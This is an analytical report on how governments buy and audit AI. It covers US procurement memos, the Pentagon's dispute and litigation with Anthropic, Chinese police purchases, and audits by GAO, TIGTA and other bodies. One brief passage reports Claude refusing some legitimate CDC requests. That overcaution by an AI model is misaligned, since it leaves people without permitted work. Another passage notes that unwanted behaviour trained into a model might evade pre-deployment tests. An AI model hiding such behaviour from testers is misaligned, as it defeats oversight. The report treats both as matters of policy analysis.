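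If a benefits agency's fraud model flags a woman for changing her address and bank in the same month, an inspector general who investigates a year later needs the input data, the score and the version of the model that produced it. The vendor may have replaced the model twice by then. An inspector who has the logs and the old version can rerun her claim with the old address and see whether the score falls. If only the current model is available, the inspector can find out how it would treat her today, which may be quite different.

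With testing rights, the agency could check the model more broadly by running 10,000 old claims with known outcomes through it and counting how many honest claimants it flags. The vendor must not see these claims beforehand, because it could tune the model to do well on them. M-25-22 lets a vendor do the testing when that is "most appropriate", but the agency must watch closely and get enough detail to verify the results, if practicable.

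Auditors can demand records from an agency, but this doesn't help if the agency never got them from the vendor. The memo's provisions on testing are strict, but those on logs and updates are much weaker. It only encourages agencies to make vendors prove that a new version works before releasing it, or restore the old one if it doesn't. An agency could follow the memo, test a model thoroughly in January, and be using an untested successor by March.

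Exit terms matter because an auditor's recommendation to stop using a system has little force if stopping would seriously disrupt the agency's work. The memo tells agencies to look for lock-in while comparing products, and to arrange to transfer data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract.

M-25-22 has much the same exemptions as M-25-21 for national security, intelligence agencies and common commercial products. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, although agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose it.

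### Government-wide discounts

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates prices for the whole government. That August it made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 for the first year, and Google charged less than 50 cents.

One buyer acting for every agency should get better terms than dozens acting separately. It can also write good clauses on data and testing once for every agency to use, which would address the shortage of experts that GAO found. But a vendor doesn't expect to charge $1 for long, and in the meantime staff learn the product and build their routines around it.

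A vendor's power to raise the price later depends on the cost of leaving:

largest extra charge per year = switching cost ÷ years the agency expects to stay

If an agency plans to use a system for three more years and switching to a rival would cost $6 million in retraining and rebuilt software, the current vendor can charge up to $2 million a year more than the rival before switching saves money. If the contract's exit terms cut the switching cost to $1.5 million, that premium falls to $500,000 a year.

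In a footnote to M-25-22, Vought suggests that agencies favour vendors that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts, because these encourage an agency to concentrate its spending on one supplier. OneGov works against this advice because it depends on volume discounts.

GSA has reduced the risk by dealing with several vendors. Its USAi platform gives agencies access to competing models in one place, so an agency can change its chatbot without negotiating a new contract. GSA also chose to pay by use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it didn't expect most employees to use the tool much. These arrangements protect agencies better than a low price from one company does, at least for simple chatbots.

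Central purchasing also makes it easier for the White House to remove a vendor. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA immediately suspended the company's models on USAi. A platform that makes agencies less dependent on a vendor thus gives the president more control over which vendors they can use.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance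 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a person directing it.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering the department to include "any lawful use" wording. His AI strategy called for models free of vendors' limits on lawful military use.

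On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it.

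Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products and gave those such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

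Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Its objection to surveillance was mainly legal. AI can do things with data about Americans that lawmakers did not foresee, so a use could be lawful only because the law was out of date. This is another instance of the pacing problem, and here a vendor proposed to fill the gap in the law by contract. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported the company in court with a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect.

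The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say in military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, not corporations seeking profit.

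Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence for this is weak. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A vendor could still train unwanted behaviour into its next model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, but the tests can miss such behaviour.

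Vendor safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were deliberate on Anthropic's part.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating continued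 use of Claude as a national security risk.

The vote was two to one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that the model was unpredictable. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. Unpredictability is a real risk, but since every large language model has it, it is a better reason to test all of them than to exclude one.

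On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main concern, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

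For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude, but civilian agencies can use it again. MeriTalk reported that the San Francisco court temporarily blocked the wider ban in late March. Neither case threatens the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon may pick whichever AI vendor it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

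In early March, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the work was still under way. Claude reportedly stayed in use during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Several civilian agencies, however, blocked Claude within days of the order. The difference suggests that lock-in depends less on the model than on how deeply an agency has built it into other systems.

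### Whether vendor limits can replace public oversight

A usage policy can take effect faster than a law because a company can write one in a few weeks. The company also knows from its own tests where its model fails. Anthropic's limits also caused a public argument about military AI that probably would not have happened if the company had quietly signed. Judges, civil liberties groups and retired officers took part, and the emails between the two sides became evidence.

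But a usage policy is a weak check on what the government does. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for them, but the company had no access to the scores and could not block anything. It would have learned of a violation only if someone had told it. An inspector general with access to those records could have discovered one without a tip.

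A company can also change its policy whenever it likes, and Anthropic had already offered to give up most of its restrictions. Nobody elected its managers, and an American whom the military watched unlawfully could not appeal to them. The limits also covered only one vendor's models. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Refusing work does less to protect the public if a rival will accept it, though the vendor still avoids taking part in something it objects to.

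AFPI's objection to a private veto is therefore partly right, but it depends on officials answering to the public for how they use AI. In classified work, outsiders often can't find out how officials use it, and the OMB memos mostly don't apply. "Any lawful use" is a reasonable contract term when the law is clear and someone independent checks compliance, but when the law is old and the use is secret, it leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is allowed.

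Congress could put Anthropic's two limits, or better-drafted versions of them, into a statute. They would then bind every vendor and the department, and inspectors general could enforce them using logs that the contracts require. Until Congress acts, a vendor's refusal is a useful warning that the law has a gap, but it becomes less useful if companies expect to lose all their government business for refusing.

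### Early access to new models

The White House has also sought influence over models before anyone buys them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

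Early access could improve oversight if government testers used the 30 days to look for dangerous abilities. It could also just give agencies a head start in using the models, or give officials leverage over companies whose usage policies they dislike. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which of these effects early access mostly has.

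### Police purchases in China

Court records show in detail how one government treated one vendor. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers far more purchases and examines whether political demand influences what a state buys and what its companies then develop. The economists collected nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified purchases of facial recognition by local police. They matched these with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports.

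Their first test compares each prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) with itself over time. In simplified form:

police AI purchases next quarter = prefecture effect + quarter effect + b × unrest this quarter

The prefecture effect serves the same purpose as the country effect in Niu's model. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country, such as cheaper cameras or a new national strategy. The estimate of b is positive and statistically significant, so police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

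Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a factory closure that led to protests and also prompted the province to send extra money. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on police budgets. Purchases also increased after unrest that they could attribute to the weather.

They then asked whether the technology worked. They could not measure its effect on unrest directly because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so they looked at weather that normally favours protest. This weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition, which is decent evidence that the purchases suppressed protest. But the database relies on news reports, and police who can identify protesters may also deter people from talking to journalists, so some of the decline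 could reflect less reporting rather than less protest.

The economists also found that firms that won these police contracts produced about 49% more new software products over the next two years. The increase included both commercial and government software, and the firms became more likely to export. One likely reason is that police work gives a company large amounts of video for training its models. The economists found no measurable harm to competitors without contracts.

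According to the supply argument, companies produce AI and governments then adopt it. In China, the government also influenced what companies produced. Local officials' fear of unrest determined what the police bought, and those purchases improved what the industry could make. The finding concerns one technology in an authoritarian state before chatbots became common, and the contracts don't show how police used what they bought. The same demand might meet more resistance in a country where courts can exclude unlawful evidence and newspapers can investigate the police.

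### How much each influence matters

Vendors have the most influence over when agencies adopt AI and on what terms. They add features that nobody requested, set introductory prices and decide how easily agencies can leave. They have much less influence over what agencies use AI for, as long as agencies can buy from other vendors. For example, Anthropic could prohibit two uses of its own model, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with other vendors' models.

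A vendor with no close rival is in a stronger position. In April 2026, weeks after Trump had told agencies to drop Anthropic permanently, the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The court had blocked the wider ban by then, but no court had required the agencies to use the model. A capable enough product can evidently overcome a strong political objection, at least for some tasks.

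An agency's mission explains most of the ordinary purchases in GAO's sample. FEMA wanted to find damaged buildings and Veterans Affairs wanted to detect seizures, and both would probably have wanted to do so under any president. Political priorities turned the government against Claude, since neither the agencies' missions nor the vendors' products changed much in the week it happened. Political priorities also led Chinese police to buy facial recognition after protests. Politics therefore seems to matter most for the coercive uses of AI and for deciding which limits a vendor may set.

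Officials often cite rivalry between states, but its influence is harder to weigh. It affects a whole country at once, so the quarter effect in the Chinese study would absorb it. Rivalry may raise total military spending on AI considerably, but it can't explain why one prefecture bought more cameras than its neighbour, or why the Pentagon spent months removing a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

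## What auditors find when they examine agencies

Inventories and contracts mostly contain agencies' and vendors' own descriptions of their systems, but an auditor can ask for proof. Since 2024, GAO and several inspectors general have examined how large US agencies manage their AI, and audit offices in Europe and Australia have done similar work. These auditors usually check an agency's records and seldom test the software.

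### How an AI audit works

Many audits start with a request from lawmakers. The auditors then choose criteria, the standards they will judge the agency against. A US auditor can use a law, a White House memo such as M-25-21, or the agency's own policy. For example, Internal Revenue Service (the US tax agency) policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact AI uses, so an auditor can ask to see those reviews.

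Auditors can also write their own criteria. *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability* (Martin, 2021) reports that GAO did this in 2021 with help from experts in government, industry and nonprofits. The framework covers data, performance, monitoring and governance, and GAO suggests that agencies also use it when they choose and run AI systems.

GAO applied the framework to a Department of Homeland Security cybersecurity tool that detects personal information. The department had fully followed four of 11 key practices and partly followed five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. It had not followed the other two, which were to document the sources of the data used to develop the tool and to assess whether that data was reliable.

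The choice of criteria limits what an auditor can criticise. M-25-21 dropped the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, so an auditor who uses the memo as a standard can't fault an agency for failing to notify them.

For its 2025 review of generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it. This was a practical way to find users, but it left out any agency that used generative AI without publicly reporting it.

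Most of the evidence comes from documents and interviews. For another 2025 review, which covered federal AI requirements and advisory groups, GAO read laws, executive orders and charters and interviewed officials. GAO's right to see records doesn't guarantee that officials will explain them. OMB and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors for that review, although the science office sent written comments. Officials from both had given interviews for the generative AI review.

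Most published audits of AI only review documents. An auditor of the fraud-check model described earlier, for example, could ask for its impact assessment. With more time, she could repeat one of the tests in the assessment and see whether she gets the same error rate. To find out whether the model harms people, she would have to re-examine claims it had flagged and count the honest ones.

### Staff and safeguards at the Defense Department

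The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual AI uses, so an audit is one of the few ways outsiders can learn how it manages them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2026, reviews what the department calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department also expects Responsible AI to speed up adoption, because people are more willing to use a system they trust.

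In 2022 the department set out 64 lines of effort, including developing tools and processes for applying its ethical principles throughout a system's life. In April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). At the average pace so far, the department would need about three more years to complete them.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. The head of the CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior official. In August 2025 the department moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering. The move added a layer of management between the people who write the safeguards and the leaders who can make the Army or Navy follow them.

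The CDAO's Responsible AI division is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

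The department had reported 378 AI uses by that month, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. That is at least 126 uses for each person in the division. The ratio exaggerates the workload, because the services and agencies have their own Responsible AI leads and do most of the work on individual systems. But those leads still need someone to answer their questions and pass on what others have learned.

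A council of officials from across the department was supposed to do this. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the CDAO was busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during this period that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it set up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

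GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025. They were the five armed services, three defence agencies and two commands, and each answered questions about one AI system. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
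| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified them; four had not |
| Requirements for the system that matched the department's Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |

More of the ten had started to set up an oversight body than had identified the risks of the system they described. Some of the systems may have been too early in development for a full risk review, but an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system is harder to excuse.

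GAO warned that ten systems can't represent the whole department. The respondents had a reason to make their systems look well run, so the gaps they admitted are more believable than the safeguards they claimed. The Marine Corps said it could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

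The department's definition of Responsible AI has also changed since GAO began the audit. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy "clarified" that the term means using models without vendor restrictions that may limit lawful military uses. The programme started with ethical principles and now also has to remove some limits. If GAO repeats the review under the new definition, the department could score better without adding any safeguards.

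### Missing records at the tax agency

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency left 65 of them out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. The remaining 61 match the number FedScoop found in the Treasury Department's published list, so the public count seems to have been correct, though it covered less than half of the agency's AI uses.

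The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) issued an audit of the IRS's AI risk management on 24 September 2026. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI by then and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. In an excerpt published by Targeted News Service, TIGTA cites the requirements of M-25-21 as the background to the audit.

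Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that programme managers and data scientists told TIGTA auditors they had checked the data behind five AI uses. They had documents describing the procedures for one use, but no testing documents for the other four. Managers conceded that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they had not made keeping them a priority.

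The staff may well have done the checks, but without records nobody can confirm that they did or repeat the checks after the data changes. An inspector general who later investigates a complaint about one of these models would have to rely on what employees remember.

Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if TIGTA had chosen them at random from a long list, the 95% confidence interval for the share without testing documents would run from 28% to 99%.

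The IRS agreed with the findings. It told TIGTA that it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data, and it promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. Agencies were supposed to have these assessments by 3 April or stop using the systems. Unless the IRS had waivers, some of its high-impact AI ran for months after the deadline without a required safeguard. TIGTA could report this but could not force the IRS to stop using the systems.

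### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies and helps them win federal contracts, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. It posted its first in March 2026, about two months late. The gap came to light in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report mainly about how AI affects small business contracting and research.

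SBA officials told GAO they had believed the agency had no systems it needed to report, according to Hansen of MeriTalk, although at least one was in use. They could not fully explain why nobody had published the lists, but they blamed poor documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

The SBA did have a list of 21 AI uses in 2024 but kept it internal, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Officials said that by March 2025 each use had been retired or paused, or had never been deployed. They had ordered the pause to check the projects against President Trump's new executive orders and the priorities of a new chief information officer. That post changed hands several times early in the administration, and its current holder is also the chief AI officer.

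The SBA still had to report its systems, because OMB's rules also cover pilots and recently retired systems. One of its tools had screened pandemic loan programmes for fraud since 2021. A borrower whose application was flagged could not have learned about the tool from a public inventory.

The SBA's first public list has seven uses, all in early development. Anyone who compared the published inventories would conclude that the agency was just starting to try AI, but it had already used AI and stopped. The case also makes other reports of no AI use look less reliable, including those from three of the 23 agencies whose inventories GAO audited in 2023.

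The explanation seems to be disorganisation more than secrecy. GAO found that the SBA had no procedures to make sure somebody compiled and published the list. It recommended that the agency write some, and the SBA agreed.

### Audits in Europe and Australia

Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve national audit offices asked a common set of questions about their governments' AI. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices, combines the results. Israel's office led the project, and the other participants were the offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

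The offices chose nine topics by vote, including budgets, regulation, security, staff and individual projects, and wrote more than 92 questions about them. Some questions called for a yes, a no or a number, which made the answers easier to compare. Others were open-ended, and the team grouped the answers under common terms. Not every office could get an answer to every question.

All 12 countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. The auditors conclude that "institutional ownership is ahead of operational guidance". A government can assign responsibility by decree, but useful guidance takes longer because somebody has to work out how to test a chatbot or when an official should overrule a risk score. Until that work is done, officials can ask the oversight body how to use AI properly but may not get a useful answer.

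The OECD's survey showed the same pattern. The two results are not fully independent, because nine of the 12 countries took part in both exercises and officials in the same ministries may have answered both sets of questions. GAO's survey of the Pentagon offers some separate support, since nine of the ten respondents had at least begun to set up oversight bodies but only six had identified risks.

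The auditors also found that fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget. Many countries reported that AI had made their staff more productive, but they monitored their projects inconsistently and mostly measured efficiency.

The parallel audit is more useful for comparing governments' preparations than for judging particular systems. Its evidence also varies in age, and one of the national audits it draws on dates from April 2023, nearly three years before the team published its report in March 2026.

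In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), Australia's audit office rated the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective". The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, and most lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The IRS had a similar problem, which suggests that large tax agencies find it easier to build models than to document them, whatever their governments' rules.

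### Whether agencies carry out recommendations

Auditors sometimes find that agencies have done what they were told. According to Longterm Wiki, a GAO review found that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements it examined from President Biden's 2023 executive order, each with a March 2024 deadline. These included setting up a White House AI council and making plans to recruit AI staff, which are easier to finish than testing hundreds of systems.

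When auditors find problems, they recommend changes and track what the agency does. GAO lists a recommendation as open until it has confirmed the agency's action. Inspectors general also use the word "resolved". In reports by the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG), it means only that managers have agreed to act or proposed a solution, and auditors mark the recommendation "closed" once they have verified the work.

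The record so far is mixed:

| Recommendation | Agency's response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2022: Defense should regularly review its AI strategy | Set up a yearly review in March 2024 | Carried out |
| GAO, 2023: Defense should set a timeline for defining its AI workforce | Partly agreed; asked for more money | Open; no news from the department as of September 2025 |
| Defense inspector general, 2024: two changes at the CDAO | Acted on one and agreed to the other | One closed, one resolved |
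| TIGTA, 2024: the IRS should speed up its AI governance and restrict staff access to outside AI sites | Agreed | Both parts listed as open |
| GAO, May 2026: the SBA should write procedures for its inventory | Agreed | Open |
| GAO, October 2026: Defense should give its council a charter and address its staffing needs | Agreed by email | Open |

Agencies accept most recommendations, at least in part, but accepting one takes little effort. The strategy recommendation that GAO marked as carried out called for a written process, while the workforce recommendation needs money and a lot of staff time. GAO notes that the department planned to finish assigning job codes to its AI workers in September 2026, nearly three years after the original report. The table covers too few cases to show what share of recommendations agencies complete.

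When agencies don't carry out recommendations, auditors tend to report the problems again as new findings. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) found that the office (CDAO) was overdue on required work. Two years later GAO found that the CDAO was short of staff and had a council that had stopped meeting for months. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May 2026, so GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

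In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), TIGTA had already urged IRS managers to set up the new governance structure faster, noting that the agency had worked with AI-like technology since as early as 2008. According to the federal inspectors general's list of open recommendations, TIGTA also used this evaluation to recommend that the IRS search its network traffic logs for employees' visits to public chatbot sites and block more of those sites. Such use rarely appears in an inventory, but auditors can look for traces of it.

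Congress can require an agency to follow an auditor's recommendation. The House has passed the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would require the SBA to report on its use of AI. The legislation would also require the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation and send lawmakers a plan within 45 days of enactment. However, a 2022 law already required the inventory, and the SBA ignored it for years, so a new law will probably help only if someone checks that the agency complies.

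The formal record can also understate what audits achieve, because managers have an obvious reason to fix a problem before auditors publish it. The Pentagon's council started meeting again in August 2025, during GAO's review. The SBA published its first inventory two months before GAO's report. The IRS had adopted procedures for checking data by the time it replied to TIGTA. Other pressures could explain some of these changes.

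An audit sometimes gets credit for a change that was already coming. In October 2023 President Biden ordered OMB to write government-wide guidance on AI. In December GAO criticised the lack of such guidance in a report with 35 recommendations, and OMB issued the guidance three months later.

### Late reports and unmeasured harm

GAO's review of the Defense Department took just over two years, from September 2024 to October 2026. The survey answers were 14 months old when GAO published them, although it had updated its descriptions of the systems to March 2026. If the department's AI uses grew as fast as the civilian inventory did in 2025, the department had about 84% more of them at publication than when the survey ended. Congress therefore received survey results from a time when the programme was smaller and followed an earlier strategy.

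Audit delays matter less when the problem persists. The CDAO's vacancies and missing charter were still worth reporting in October, but a vendor may have replaced a flawed model by the time auditors publish their findings.

Auditors also tend to look where they or lawmakers expect trouble. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it makes their findings a poor guide to how the average agency behaves. The IRS and SBA audits, for example, don't establish that most agencies lack records or hide their inventories. Similarly, more critical reports might mean that agencies are managing AI worse or that auditors are looking harder. An audit office could tell which by drawing a random sample of deployed systems each year and asking the same questions about each.

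The biggest gap in these audits is evidence of harm. Their main findings concern staff, plans and paperwork. TIGTA warned that poorly checked data could make the tax agency's models inaccurate or biased and cause significant financial losses, but its finding about missing documents doesn't show that any taxpayer suffered. GAO's review of purchases found that four agencies were not collecting lessons from their mistakes, but did not estimate what those mistakes had cost the public.

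TIGTA has tried to examine the performance of the IRS chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions. Cohn (2026) notes in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. But Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the IRS's performance data was unreliable, which limited the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots worked.

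An auditor can sometimes make up for bad data by collecting new data. Suppose she draws 400 claims at random from those that a fraud model flagged last year, re-examines each file and finds that 120 of the claimants were honest. The model's rate of false accusations among flagged claims is about 30%, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. If each file takes two hours, the review would take one person about five months. She could then check how long the honest claimants had waited for their money. To estimate how much fraud the model missed, she would need to sample claims it did not flag as well.

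Agencies that investigate the cases their models select already have much of this information. The IRS uses AI to choose some tax returns for examination, and each completed examination shows whether the taxpayer owed more. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the agency could use these results in its selection models, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. The results would also show how many of the people the models selected had done nothing wrong.

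## Whether audit offices and legislatures can build the capacity they need

An oversight body's capacity consists of legal access, independence, staff, money and tools, and a shortage of any one can stop a review. For example, an auditor who wants to re-examine 400 flagged claims needs a legal right to see the files, and the officials she is auditing must not be able to fire her or stop her from publishing. She also needs colleagues who understand the model, enough money for about five months of work, and software that can find the claims.

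Auditors can have trouble getting data even when nobody disputes their right to it. In 2014, auditors at Brazil's Comptroller General's Office (CGU), the federal executive's internal auditor, wanted to screen tender notices by computer. The notices were public, but the purchasing website made visitors solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The ministry in charge did not object to sharing the files, but the state company that ran the site would have charged for the work and put it in a queue. *Alice* (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022) reports that one of the auditors personally paid a service whose workers solved the puzzles for about 50 US cents per thousand.

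The CGU's staff also shrank each year, from 2,884 in January 2012 to 2,060 in December 2020, because it held no recruitment competitions. Over the same period, yearly federal purchases rose from 72 billion to 98 billion reais. Purchases per employee nearly doubled, though inflation accounts for much of that. Money doesn't always solve a staff shortage, since most of the authorised posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division stayed vacant.

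A loss of independence is harder to notice. If a president dismisses an inspector general, the office keeps its staff, budget and legal powers, and may go on publishing reports that look much like the old ones.

### Why audit offices' pilots stall

For the OECD paper *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 audit institutions from 14 countries and the European Union. Most had made basic preparations for using AI. Percentages in Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* imply that 10 had a formal AI strategy, 12 had internal guidelines, and 13 offered training. Thirteen also had at least one AI tool in production, but that count doesn't distinguish between a tool that translates documents and one that screens every contract in the country.

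The offices use AI to look for anomalies in purchasing and financial records, and to predict which public bodies are likely to get into financial trouble or break the rules. They also use it to extract data from scanned files, search past work, and draft, summarise or translate documents. A few analyse satellite or drone images.

These are examples of auditing with AI. Auditing AI means examining a system that an agency runs, such as the fraud-check model. The two overlap, since both require data specialists and access to agencies' databases. But an office could become good at finding suspicious invoices and still have nobody who knows how to test whether a model wrongly flags honest people.

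Many of the tools remain small or experimental. Heyaca and Pallotta attribute this to fragmented data, a lack of in-house expertise and rules that are still changing. A pilot can run on one ministry's records, cleaned by hand. Full use requires a steady supply of data from dozens of agencies, and one may identify a supplier by tax number and another by name. Auditors at Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that agencies used many names for the same item, and had to negotiate with ministries for access to databases. Staff also have to repair the tool whenever an agency changes its file format.

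Agencies face much the same obstacles as auditors. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that most of the government AI uses it analysed had moved beyond small pilots but had not spread past the office or process they started in. Auditors are trying to keep up with these agencies, usually with less money.

### What Alice speeds up

The CGU's screening tool, Alice, took years to reach full use. Every day it collects new purchases from federal purchasing sites and the official gazette. It searches the documents and compares them with other databases, looking for about 40 kinds of risk, such as conditions that restrict competition. It then emails alerts to auditors and the agency making the purchase. For the largest and riskiest purchases, it also opens an audit task requiring an auditor to confirm or dismiss the alert.

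OECD's *AI in public procurement* reports that Alice cut the average audit time from 400 days to eight. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice*, an entry on the OECD's public innovation site, also gives these figures, but for two different kinds of audit. Traditional evaluations took more than 400 days on average, and the preventive audits that Alice starts take eight.

Eight days is also the deadline for reviewing a tender, according to Rocha and colleagues. Auditors have eight calendar days from the publication of a notice, so that the agency can correct it before bidding. Traditional audits usually examined a contract while it was running or after it had ended. Reviewing one tender in eight days is a smaller job than an audit that took 400 days.

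Checking tenders earlier is still an improvement. Before Alice, the CGU checked tenders in advance only if somebody complained or an auditor chose to look. Once a government has paid a bad contractor, it may need years of legal proceedings to get the money back.

Rocha and colleagues also give figures for 2021 that show where the work now piles up:

| Stage | Number in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Purchases that Alice screened | 139,566 |
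| Purchases within the CGU's authority | 35,461 |
| Alerts about those purchases | 4,528 |
| Alerts with a recorded analysis | 646 |
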